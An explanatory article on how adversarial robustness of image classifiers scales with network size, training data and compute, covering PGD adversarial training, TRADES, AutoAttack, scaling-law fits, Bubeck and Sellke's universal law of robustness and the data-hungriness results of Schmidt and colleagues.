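# How adversarial robustness scales with model size, data and compute

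## How robustness and its growth with scale are measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay correct when an attacker deliberately alters its input. Most of the research is on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes; newer work is on language models. Accuracy on unaltered inputs has risen as developers have used larger models, more training data and more computation. Since at least 2017, researchers have measured whether robustness rises in the same way. They disagree about whether model size or data matters more, whether adding computation eventually stops helping, and whether extra computation helps attackers more than defenders.

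### One altered image

In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. This changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), reproduces the same kind of picture, in which the original shows a panda and the altered copy is classified as a gibbon. The pattern changed each colour value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, so a person sees no difference.

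To find the pattern, Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the network's loss (a numerical measure of its error) with respect to every colour value in the image. The gradient's sign for each value shows whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss. They ignored the gradient's size and moved every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that would raise the loss.

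A change this small can matter because an image has so many values. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m and every input moves by ε in the worst direction, the output moves by ε × m × n. With 150,000 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the output moves by 10.5, though no single input has changed visibly.

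The factor m × n is the unit's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. Whole networks have Lipschitz constants too, and a small one limits how much an attacker can change the output with a small change to the input. If the correct class leads the runner-up by a score of 2, and that lead has a Lipschitz constant of 10, then no input change smaller than 0.2 can flip the answer.

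### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what access to the model. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the whole network, including its weights, and may add any perturbation δ whose size stays within a limit ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed δ. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly.

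The size of a perturbation can be measured in different ways. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single colour value, so an attacker can change every value by the full amount at once. An ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line length of the whole perturbation, so a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others. CIFAR-10, the most common test set in this field, consists of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, with 3,072 colour values per image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or about 0.03 per value. A perturbation that changes every value by this amount has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 limit on the same images is only 0.5, which allows an attacker to change one value by half the brightness range or every value by a little over 2/255. Robust accuracies under the two limits are therefore not comparable.

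Researchers choose these budgets to be small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues regard robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient, because a real attacker could also rotate the picture or paste a patch on it.

### Training against an attack

The standard defence is adversarial training: attack the training images, and train the network on the attacked versions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

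min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that maximizes the loss (the inner maximum), and the defender looks for weights that minimize this worst-case loss (the outer minimum).

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step attack with smaller steps:

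1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed image.
3. Move every colour value one step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge.
5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use ten attack steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. With this budget, a colour value of 100 on the 0–255 scale may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient always points upward, the first five steps take it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108, where it stays. In a real attack, thousands of values move together and the gradient signs can change between steps.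 After the last step, the defender updates the weights on the attacked image. The next update needs a new attack because the network has changed.

Many later studies replace this loss with TRADES, a method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into two parts. Natural error covers the images that the model gets wrong anyway. Boundary error covers those it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed change can push them across. The TRADES loss has one term for each:

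L(f(x), y) + β × max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's predicted probabilities shift when the attacker alters the image. This term does not use the label y, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues wrote as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts in training. They trained a ResNet-18, a small standard network, on CIFAR-10 with different values of β. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered natural accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack from 26.53% to 50.64%. Some of the difference between two published models may therefore come from β rather than from size or data.

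The attack also accounts for most of the compute in adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this compute in forward passes, where one forward pass runs the network once on an image. An ordinary training iteration takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, which computes gradients for both the weights and the intermediate layers. A PGD step takes about two units, because the attacker needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, which reduces the backward pass to about one unit. Ten steps take 20 units, and TRADES needs one more forward pass on the unaltered image for comparison, which brings the attack to 21. The weight update then takes six units, two for forward passes on both versions of the image and four for the backward pass through both. The total is 27 units, about nine times as much as ordinary training. Using fewer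 attack steps reduces the compute but trains the model against a weaker attack.

### Upper and lower bounds

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network with a natural accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. If one attack fails on an image, another may still succeed, so every robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true figure.

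For years this let weak defences pass as strong ones. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. They use different losses because the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero when a network is very confident, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

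Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten points. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, robust accuracy fell to 7.4%.

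RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack, lists each model's architecture, its natural accuracy, its AutoAttack accuracy, any lower accuracy under another attack, and whether the developers used extra training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 robust models on it: 98 for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 20 for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, 38 for CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in a hundred classes) at ℓ∞ 8/255, and 30 for ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255. The leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are zero, models whose answers are partly random, and models that run an optimisation loop before answering, because standard attacks can fail on these even when the models are no safer. The last exclusion matters for scaling because it keeps out many defences that spend extra computation when answering.

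A certificate is a mathematical proof, for one image and one model, that no allowed change to the image alters the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a proof method may fail on an image that is in fact safe. The exact value lies between this bound and the upper bound given by attacks, and computing it is intractable in general. The two bounds are sometimes close. Croce and Hein found 93.96% robust accuracy for a model that classifies handwritten digits, and its verified lower bound was 93.32%. The gap is usually much larger on harder images.

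Papers on language models often report an attack success rate instead, which is the percentage of correctly handled inputs that the model mishandles after the attack. A classifier with 90% natural accuracy and 60% robust accuracy loses 30 of every 90 correct answers, so the attack success rate is 33%.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or accuracy from its size, its training data or the computation spent on it. Bartoldson and colleagues start from a form that Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models in 2022:

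L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss on test data, N the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D the number of training examples. A/N^α is the part of the loss that comes from the model being too small. The exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows; if α is 0.5, a model four times as large halves this term. B/D^β is the part that comes from having too little data, and its β is unrelated to the β in TRADES. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, then choose the five constants (A, B, E, α and β) that fit the results best. Since the terms add up and the data term doesn't depend on N, enlarging the model without adding data eventually does little to reduce the loss. Training computation grows roughly with N × D, so under a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to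 be trained on less data.

Including E in a formula changes its predictions little within the range of the experiments but a great deal beyond it. For example, one hypothetical law could be a pure power law in which robust error, the share of attacked images that a model gets wrong, falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. Another could include 30 points of error that never go away, while the rest halves with every tenfold increase.

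| Computation | Pure power law | Power law with a floor of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 32% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 25.6% | 32.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.1% | 30.3% |

The two laws make the same predictions in the first two rows. In the last row, one predicts nearly 87% robust accuracy, while the other is just below its 70% ceiling, even though its reducible error shrinks faster. The exponent is therefore a poor guide to robust accuracy at large scale unless the irreducible error is also reported.

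Published scaling laws for robustness differ in whether they include a limit on performance. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, fitted accuracy as a constant times computation raised to a power, with no ceiling, to runs spanning a hundredfold range of computation. Such a curve would eventually pass 100%, so it can only describe a limited range. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the irreducible-loss term, E. They fitted the TRADES loss with β = 5, which combines performance on unaltered and attacked images, and converted it to accuracy afterwards. For the fits, they measured accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, which takes far less computation than AutoAttack and gives figures about one percentage point higher.

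### Three ways to state the gap

Robust accuracy is lower than natural accuracy, and whether scale closes the gap depends partly on how one measures it. The simplest measure is natural accuracy minus robust accuracy for the same model, in percentage points. A second is the ratio of robust error to natural error, which is how many times as often the model fails under attack as it does without one. A third is the natural accuracy of the best model not trained for robustness minus the robust model's accuracy under attack. The models below are invented, and the best non-robust model has a natural accuracy of 99%.

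| Model | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points | Error ratio | Distance to best non-robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 | 4.0 | 39 |
| B | 95% | 75% | 20 | 5.0 | 24 |
| C | 70% | 60% | 10 | 1.3 | 39 |

If B is a scaled-up version of A, the gap has narrowed by ten points, but the error ratio has risen from 4 to 5 because natural error halved while robust error fell by only three eighths. Both measures can improve when accuracy on ordinary images gets worse. Model C looks best on both, though it is no more robust than A and much worse on ordinary images. A classifier that gave the same answer to every image would have no gap. The distance to the best non-robust model does not have this problem, but it grows whenever someone trains a better non-robust model, even if the robust one has not changed.

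Bunzel uses a variant of the cross-model comparison that compares the two models' natural accuracy. For model A, the difference is 9 points. This measures how much robust training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, but does not measure accuracy under attack.

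## The case that robust models must be larger

One view of how robustness scales puts model size first, because a network that resists attack has to represent a more complicated function than one that only classifies unaltered images, and so needs more parameters. Mądry and colleagues illustrated the idea with points in a plane, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose class A has examples at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B has one at (2, 1). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes. Now let an attacker move each coordinate by up to 0.6. Each example becomes a square 1.2 units wide, and a robust classifier must give the whole square one label. The squares do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but no straight line can separate them, because B's square reaches down to 0.4 while the A squares on either side reach up to 0.6. A V-shaped boundary that dips between the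 A squares can, but it takes four numbers to describe instead of the two needed for a straight line.

The example shows that robustness can require a more complicated boundary, but we need experiments to find out how much more complicated it must be for real images.

### Experiments on network size, 2017–2020

Most arguments about capacity still start from early experiments whose best scores later models have passed. Mądry and colleagues used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. They doubled its size repeatedly and trained each version on unaltered images, on one-step attacks and on PGD attacks. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. The small networks could learn the digits from unaltered images, but under PGD training they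 gave every image the same label. Attacks couldn't change that label, but it was correct for only about one image in ten.

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) read the parameter counts off a published chart. Robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters, then climbs to about 95% at 3 million.

The collapse of the small networks depends partly on the training method. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) repeated the experiment with a modified form of adversarial training, starting from a network with half as many filters as Mądry's smallest. Only this half-size network collapsed, and only in one setting of the method. So a small network's failure under standard PGD training does not prove that it is too small to represent anything better. The benefit of size also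 runs out quickly on MNIST because the dataset is easy. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) varied network width from an eighth to four times the standard on several versions of MNIST. The gains levelled off at the standard width, and the size of the training set had a larger effect on robust accuracy.

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) increased depth instead of width. They adversarially trained ResNets, a standard family of image networks, with 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 16/255 and had 2,000 PGD steps to push the network towards one randomly chosen wrong class. Causing a specific error is harder than causing any error, so the results are not comparable with RobustBench's.

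| Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% | 19.9 |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% | 19.7 |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% | 20.8 |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% | 20.5 |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% | 20.5 |

In adversarial training, going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy. In ordinary training, the same step added only 0.5 points of natural accuracy. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training. Their results support that, but the adversarially trained networks also gained natural accuracy, and the gap between their natural and robust accuracy stayed at about 20 points.

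Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, varied width and depth together on CIFAR-10. They used Wide ResNets, whose names give the number of layers and the width multiplier: WRN-28-10 has 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design. They trained every network twice, once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images from the web. These are five of their twelve sizes:

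| Network | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Gap in points, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, extra images | Gap in points, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 50.8% | 34.1 | 58.4% | 32.5 |
| WRN-28-20 | 51.8% | 35.1 | 59.9% | 31.7 |
| WRN-46-10 | 52.0% | 34.0 | 59.4% | 32.3 |
| WRN-46-15 | 52.7% | 34.0 | 60.6% | 31.2 |
| WRN-46-20 | 53.2% | 34.0 | 61.1% | 30.9 |

Robust accuracy rose by 2.4 points from the smallest network to the largest, too much to be explained by the variation between repeated runs, which was about a quarter of a point for the smallest network. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 take about the same time to train, but the deeper WRN-46-15 did better both with and without the extra images. On CIFAR-10 alone, the gap between natural and robust accuracy was 34 points for both the smallest and the largest network. With the extra images, it was 32.5 points for the smallest and 30.9 for the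 largest. The extra images helped more than size did, since the smallest network trained with them beat the largest one trained without them by five points.

Gowal and colleagues then combined their best settings in a network with 267 million parameters, WRN-70-16. It reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data, a record at the time. A network with 186 million parameters, trained the same way, reached 56.86%.

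### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke gave the capacity view a theorem. Training labels usually contain some noise, such as wrong labels or pictures that could reasonably belong to two classes. Let σ² be the average variance of the label once the input is known, which is the squared error that even a perfect predictor would make. A model whose training error is below σ² has memorised some of the noise. The theorem covers any model that does so by a margin τ:

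if training error ≤ σ² − τ, then Lip(f) ≥ C × (τ/σ) × √(nd/p)

Here Lip(f) is the model's Lipschitz constant, n the number of training examples, d the input dimension, p the number of parameters and C a constant. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and applies to inputs scaled to a typical length of about 1.

Fitting n numbers ordinarily takes about n parameters. At p = n the bound is of order √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values, so the model's output must change steeply somewhere. The bound falls to a constant only when p reaches about nd, so memorising the data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as just memorising it.

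The proof counts functions. In simplified form, with random labels of +1 and −1 and constants left out, it runs as follows:

1. Fix a single function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data.
2. Assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is then at most 2exp(−dt²/2cL²), where c depends on the data distribution.
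3. It follows that f cannot often equal +1 and also often equal −1. At least one of these values has a probability below about exp(−d/L²).
4. About half the labels are +1 and half are −1, so to fit them all f must hit its rare value about n/2 times. The probability of this is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
5. With N candidate functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N × exp(−nd/L²). This is negligible unless log N is at least about nd/L².
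6. Rounding each of p bounded parameters to a fine grid leaves a finite set of functions, with log N of about p. So p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

The argument counts only the functions that a network of a given size can represent, so it holds for any training method. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, can improve the bound by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size.

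They also show that about nd parameters are enough. A model can store all n training images and their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and output a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each stored image and as high as its label. Random points lie far apart in high dimensions, so the bumps do not overlap and the function stays smooth.

### The numbers for real datasets

Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with real data "highly speculative". It depends heavily on the value chosen for d, the dimension of the data, as the table shows. Images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the relevant dimension is probably far lower than the number of values per image.

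| Dataset | Examples (n) | Dimension (d) | n × d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all pixels | 60,000 | 784 | 4.7 × 10⁷ |
| MNIST, effective dimension | 60,000 | 15 to 150 | 10⁶ to 10⁷ |
| CIFAR-10, all colour values | 50,000 | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Full ImageNet, all colour values | 14 million | 200,000 | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| Full ImageNet, a hundredth of that dimension | 14 million | 2,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ |
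| Full ImageNet, a published estimate of dimension | 14 million | 40 | 5.6 × 10⁸ |

For MNIST, the estimated range of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters overlaps with the 200,000 to 3 million at which Mądry's networks became robust. This is a much better guess than n alone, though the tenfold range in the effective dimension makes an overlap more likely.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed a dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of colour values and arrived at 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. ImageNet networks trained for robustness then had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so they raised the "tantalizing possibility" that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. With the estimate of 40 dimensions, however, networks of the time were already large enough. The result also depends on n. Adversarial training on ImageNet normally uses the thousand-class subset of about 1.28 million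 images, not all 14 million. With 2,000 dimensions, that gives 2.6 × 10⁹ parameters, not far above the billion-parameter image models that researchers have since trained adversarially.

CIFAR-10 is a harder test for the capacity view. The law gives a parameter count of nd, which is 154 million if all 3,072 colour values in each image are counted. The networks of Gowal and colleagues ranged from 36 million to 267 million parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls from about 2 for the smallest network to 0.8 for the largest. If the effective dimension is a hundredth of 3,072, even the smallest network has more than twenty times nd parameters. Yet without extra data, the best of these networks failed on over 40% of attacked test images, and the law gives little reason to attribute that failure to a shortage of parameters.

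### Limits of the law

The law gives a necessary condition for smoothly fitting noisy training labels, which is different from achieving robust accuracy on new images. A model can meet this condition and still be useless. For example, the sum of bumps is smooth and fits every training label, but it outputs zero for a new image because that image lies far from all the stored ones.

Many robust models may not meet the law's starting assumption either. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer can avoid their conclusion by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. Developers of robust models routinely stop early, because robust accuracy on new images falls when training goes on too long. Gowal and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on held-out images, but still lost 0.64 points when they trained their baseline for 400 passes through the data instead of 200.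 The assumption fits even less well when a model trains on synthetic data and sees each image only once, because memorising the noise in an image's label doesn't help if the model never sees that image again.

Mathematicians have since tested which of the other assumptions the law depends on:

- **The data.** Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved versions that do without isoperimetry. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, assumed a weaker form of concentration, in which large deviations are rare but less rare than under isoperimetry. The original bound survives for models whose complexity, which grows roughly with p, is at most 61 times n. For much larger models the bound weakens to about n√d/p, and for some data distributions that loss is unavoidable. Under the weaker bound, n√d parameters could be enough, which for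 CIFAR-10 is 2.8 million instead of 154 million.
- **The weights.** Bubeck and Sellke required weights of bounded size and constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proved that two-layer networks obey it without any such limit, up to one logarithmic factor. Since practical networks have moderate weights, this matters more to the theory than to its application.
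- **The task.** The original theorem concerns predicting numbers. A classifier's scores can be multiplied by any positive constant without changing its answers, so their Lipschitz constant alone reveals little about robustness. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They again found that a classifier which fits noisy labels needs about nd parameters to keep that distance large. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance grew with network width. An average can hide many images that lie close to the boundary, however, and those are the ones an attacker can exploit.

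### Width, depth and shape

The law limits how smooth a network of a given size can be, but training may not find the smoothest function, and some experiments suggest that larger networks are less smooth after training. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, split robust accuracy into two requirements. The network must classify the unaltered image correctly, and its answer, right or wrong, must not change under attack. They called the share of images that meet the second requirement perturbation stability. They then trained 34-layer networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, first with the usual weight β = 6 on the robustness term and then with larger values. The lower half of the table shows the β that gave each width its highest robust accuracy.

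| Width | β | Natural accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At β = 6, stability falls as width grows, and the widest network is no more robust than the middle one. Wu and colleagues offered a theoretical reason. For networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, they derived an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant that grows with the square root of width. The constants they measured during training also rose with width, though an upper bound alone cannot show that wide networks must have large ones.

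Their own remedy was to raise β for wider networks, which made the widest network the most robust. Researchers had been choosing β on small networks and reusing it on large ones, which made width look less useful than it was. With β tuned, stability is 72% at every width, so the wider networks gain robust accuracy by classifying more unaltered images correctly. The gap between natural and robust accuracy is about 26 points at all three widths.

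Evidence on depth is mixed. One version of Bubeck and Sellke's bound appears to favour deep networks over wide ones, but the advantage nearly vanishes if the layers' combined amplification stays moderate. Gowal and colleagues found that adding depth used training time better than adding width. In *Robustness in deep learning* (2022), Zhu and colleagues instead called width "the good" and depth "the bad". They measured the average effect of random perturbations because, they argued, a Lipschitz constant describes only the worst case. Attackers do not choose perturbations at random, so this result is weak evidence about robust accuracy.

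Robustness also depends on where in the network the parameters are. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started from WRN-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks each. They trained all 125 networks with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage, then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million, and networks of about 20 million differed by up to six points. The most robust network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half the parameters of WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th. Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as shortening it. Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit to a lower Lipschitz constant, since the last stage is closest to the output.

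These results refute the claim that adding parameters anywhere makes a network more robust. They do not show that small networks are best. Removing the last stage altogether cost two points, and when Huang and colleagues scaled up their improved shape, robust accuracy kept rising, though by less and less:

| Parameters | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% | 29.7 |
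| 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% | 30.2 |
| 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% | 32.0 |
| 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% | 32.4 |
| 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% | 32.8 |

The first fourfold increase in size added 3.2 points of robust accuracy, and the last added 0.4. Natural accuracy rose faster throughout, so the gap between the two widened. More training images helped the largest network far more than the last fourfold increase in size. It scored 53.46% under AutoAttack when trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, and 61.56% when trained with a related method and 500,000 additional images.

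## The case that robust models need more data

A rival to the capacity view is that learning to resist attacks takes far more examples than learning to classify unaltered images, so most of the robustness gap comes from a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost all its training images correctly, even under attack. On new images, it was about 87% accurate without an attack but only 47% accurate under attack. The network had enough parameters to be robust on the 50,000 images it had seen, but most of that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

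### A model in which robustness needs more examples

To study this mathematically, Schmidt and colleagues used a simple artificial task, the Gaussian model. Each example x is a list of d numbers and belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1. One class is centred on an unknown vector θ and the other on −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. Every example is its class centre plus random noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate:

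x = yθ + σg, where g is standard normal noise

A simple learning rule multiplies each of the n training examples by its label and averages the results to get a weight vector w. It then assigns a new x to class +1 if the score w·x is positive and to class −1 otherwise.

Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4). If the constant of proportionality is small enough, this rule needs only one training example to reach 99% natural accuracy with high probability. For robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, they proved that the number of examples needed lies between two bounds:

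c × ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ × ε²√d

Here c and c′ are constants, and ε is at most 1/4 but not so small that one example is enough. The averaging rule achieves the upper bound, and the lower bound holds for every learning method.

For example, let d be 1 million, σ be 20, ε be 0.25 and every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1. A typical new example of class +1 then has a score of about 1 million, regardless of how many training examples the rule used. An attacker can lower that score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

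| Training examples | Average absolute weight | Attack lowers the score by | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 4.0 million | 99.4% | 0% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 2.0 million | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 16 | 4.1 | 1.02 million | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 25 | 3.3 | 0.82 million | over 99.9% | 98% |

Each weight should be +1 or −1, but with one training example it is off by about 20. On an unaltered example these errors do little harm, because they multiply random noise, and the positive and negative products mostly cancel over a million coordinates. An attacker moves every coordinate against the sign of its weight, so nothing cancels. Averaging n examples shrinks the errors in the weights by a factor of √n, and the attack becomes weaker than the signal once n reaches roughly ε²σ². Since σ² grows as √d, the number of examples needed does too. If d were 100 times as large, the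 number needed would rise from about 17 to about 170, while one example would still be enough for natural accuracy.

No learning rule can avoid this growth. Schmidt and colleagues prove this by drawing θ at random and considering the best possible estimate of it from n examples. When n is far below σ², the coordinates of this estimate are small, roughly √(n/σ²). If they are all below ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every example of class +1 and add it to every example of class −1. The two classes then have the same distribution given the training examples, so no classifier learned from those examples can do better than guessing.

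The constants in the lower bound are weak. In the numerical example, the bound rules out only n below 0.23, which is less than one data point. The theorem therefore shows how the need for data grows with dimension, but not how many images CIFAR-10 would need.

How much more data robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second task in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 and noise flips some of them. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to +1 or −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, and it needs only one example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed to become robust on them. On CIFAR-10 the same layer made no noticeable difference. Building knowledge of the data's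 structure into a network can therefore replace some training data, at least when that structure is known.

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a set of over 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. In line with the theory, natural accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

If data is scarce, a network trained for long enough should start to fit peculiarities of its training images and become less robust on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this on every dataset they tried and called it robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then fell while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

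| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually improves or holds steady as training continues, so developers were used to training for as long as they could. Rice and colleagues showed that plain PGD training matched TRADES if it was stopped when robust accuracy peaked. The published TRADES score had also come from stopping early. Much of the apparent progress in training methods had come from differences in when people stopped training.

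They then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18. Early stopping, timed using 1,000 held-out images, gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Penalising large weights, blanking out patches of images and blending pairs of images each did worse than this when training ran to the end, and added little or nothing to early stopping. Only extra images made a clear difference. With 500,000 unlabelled images and early stopping, robust accuracy reached 59.8%. Larger networks also overfitted, although their best robust accuracy was higher. A shortage of data would produce these results, but researchers still dispute the cause.

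### Unlabelled images

Labelling images costs far more than collecting them, so in 2019 two groups asked whether the extra images needed labels. There was reason to think they did not, because a network trained only for natural accuracy can label new images well, and the robustness term in TRADES does not use labels.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turned this into a three-step method:

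1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign labels to the unlabelled ones.
3. Train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss.

They proved that in the Gaussian model this works as well as having real labels, up to a constant factor. It needs only enough labelled examples for natural accuracy, and the rest can be unlabelled.

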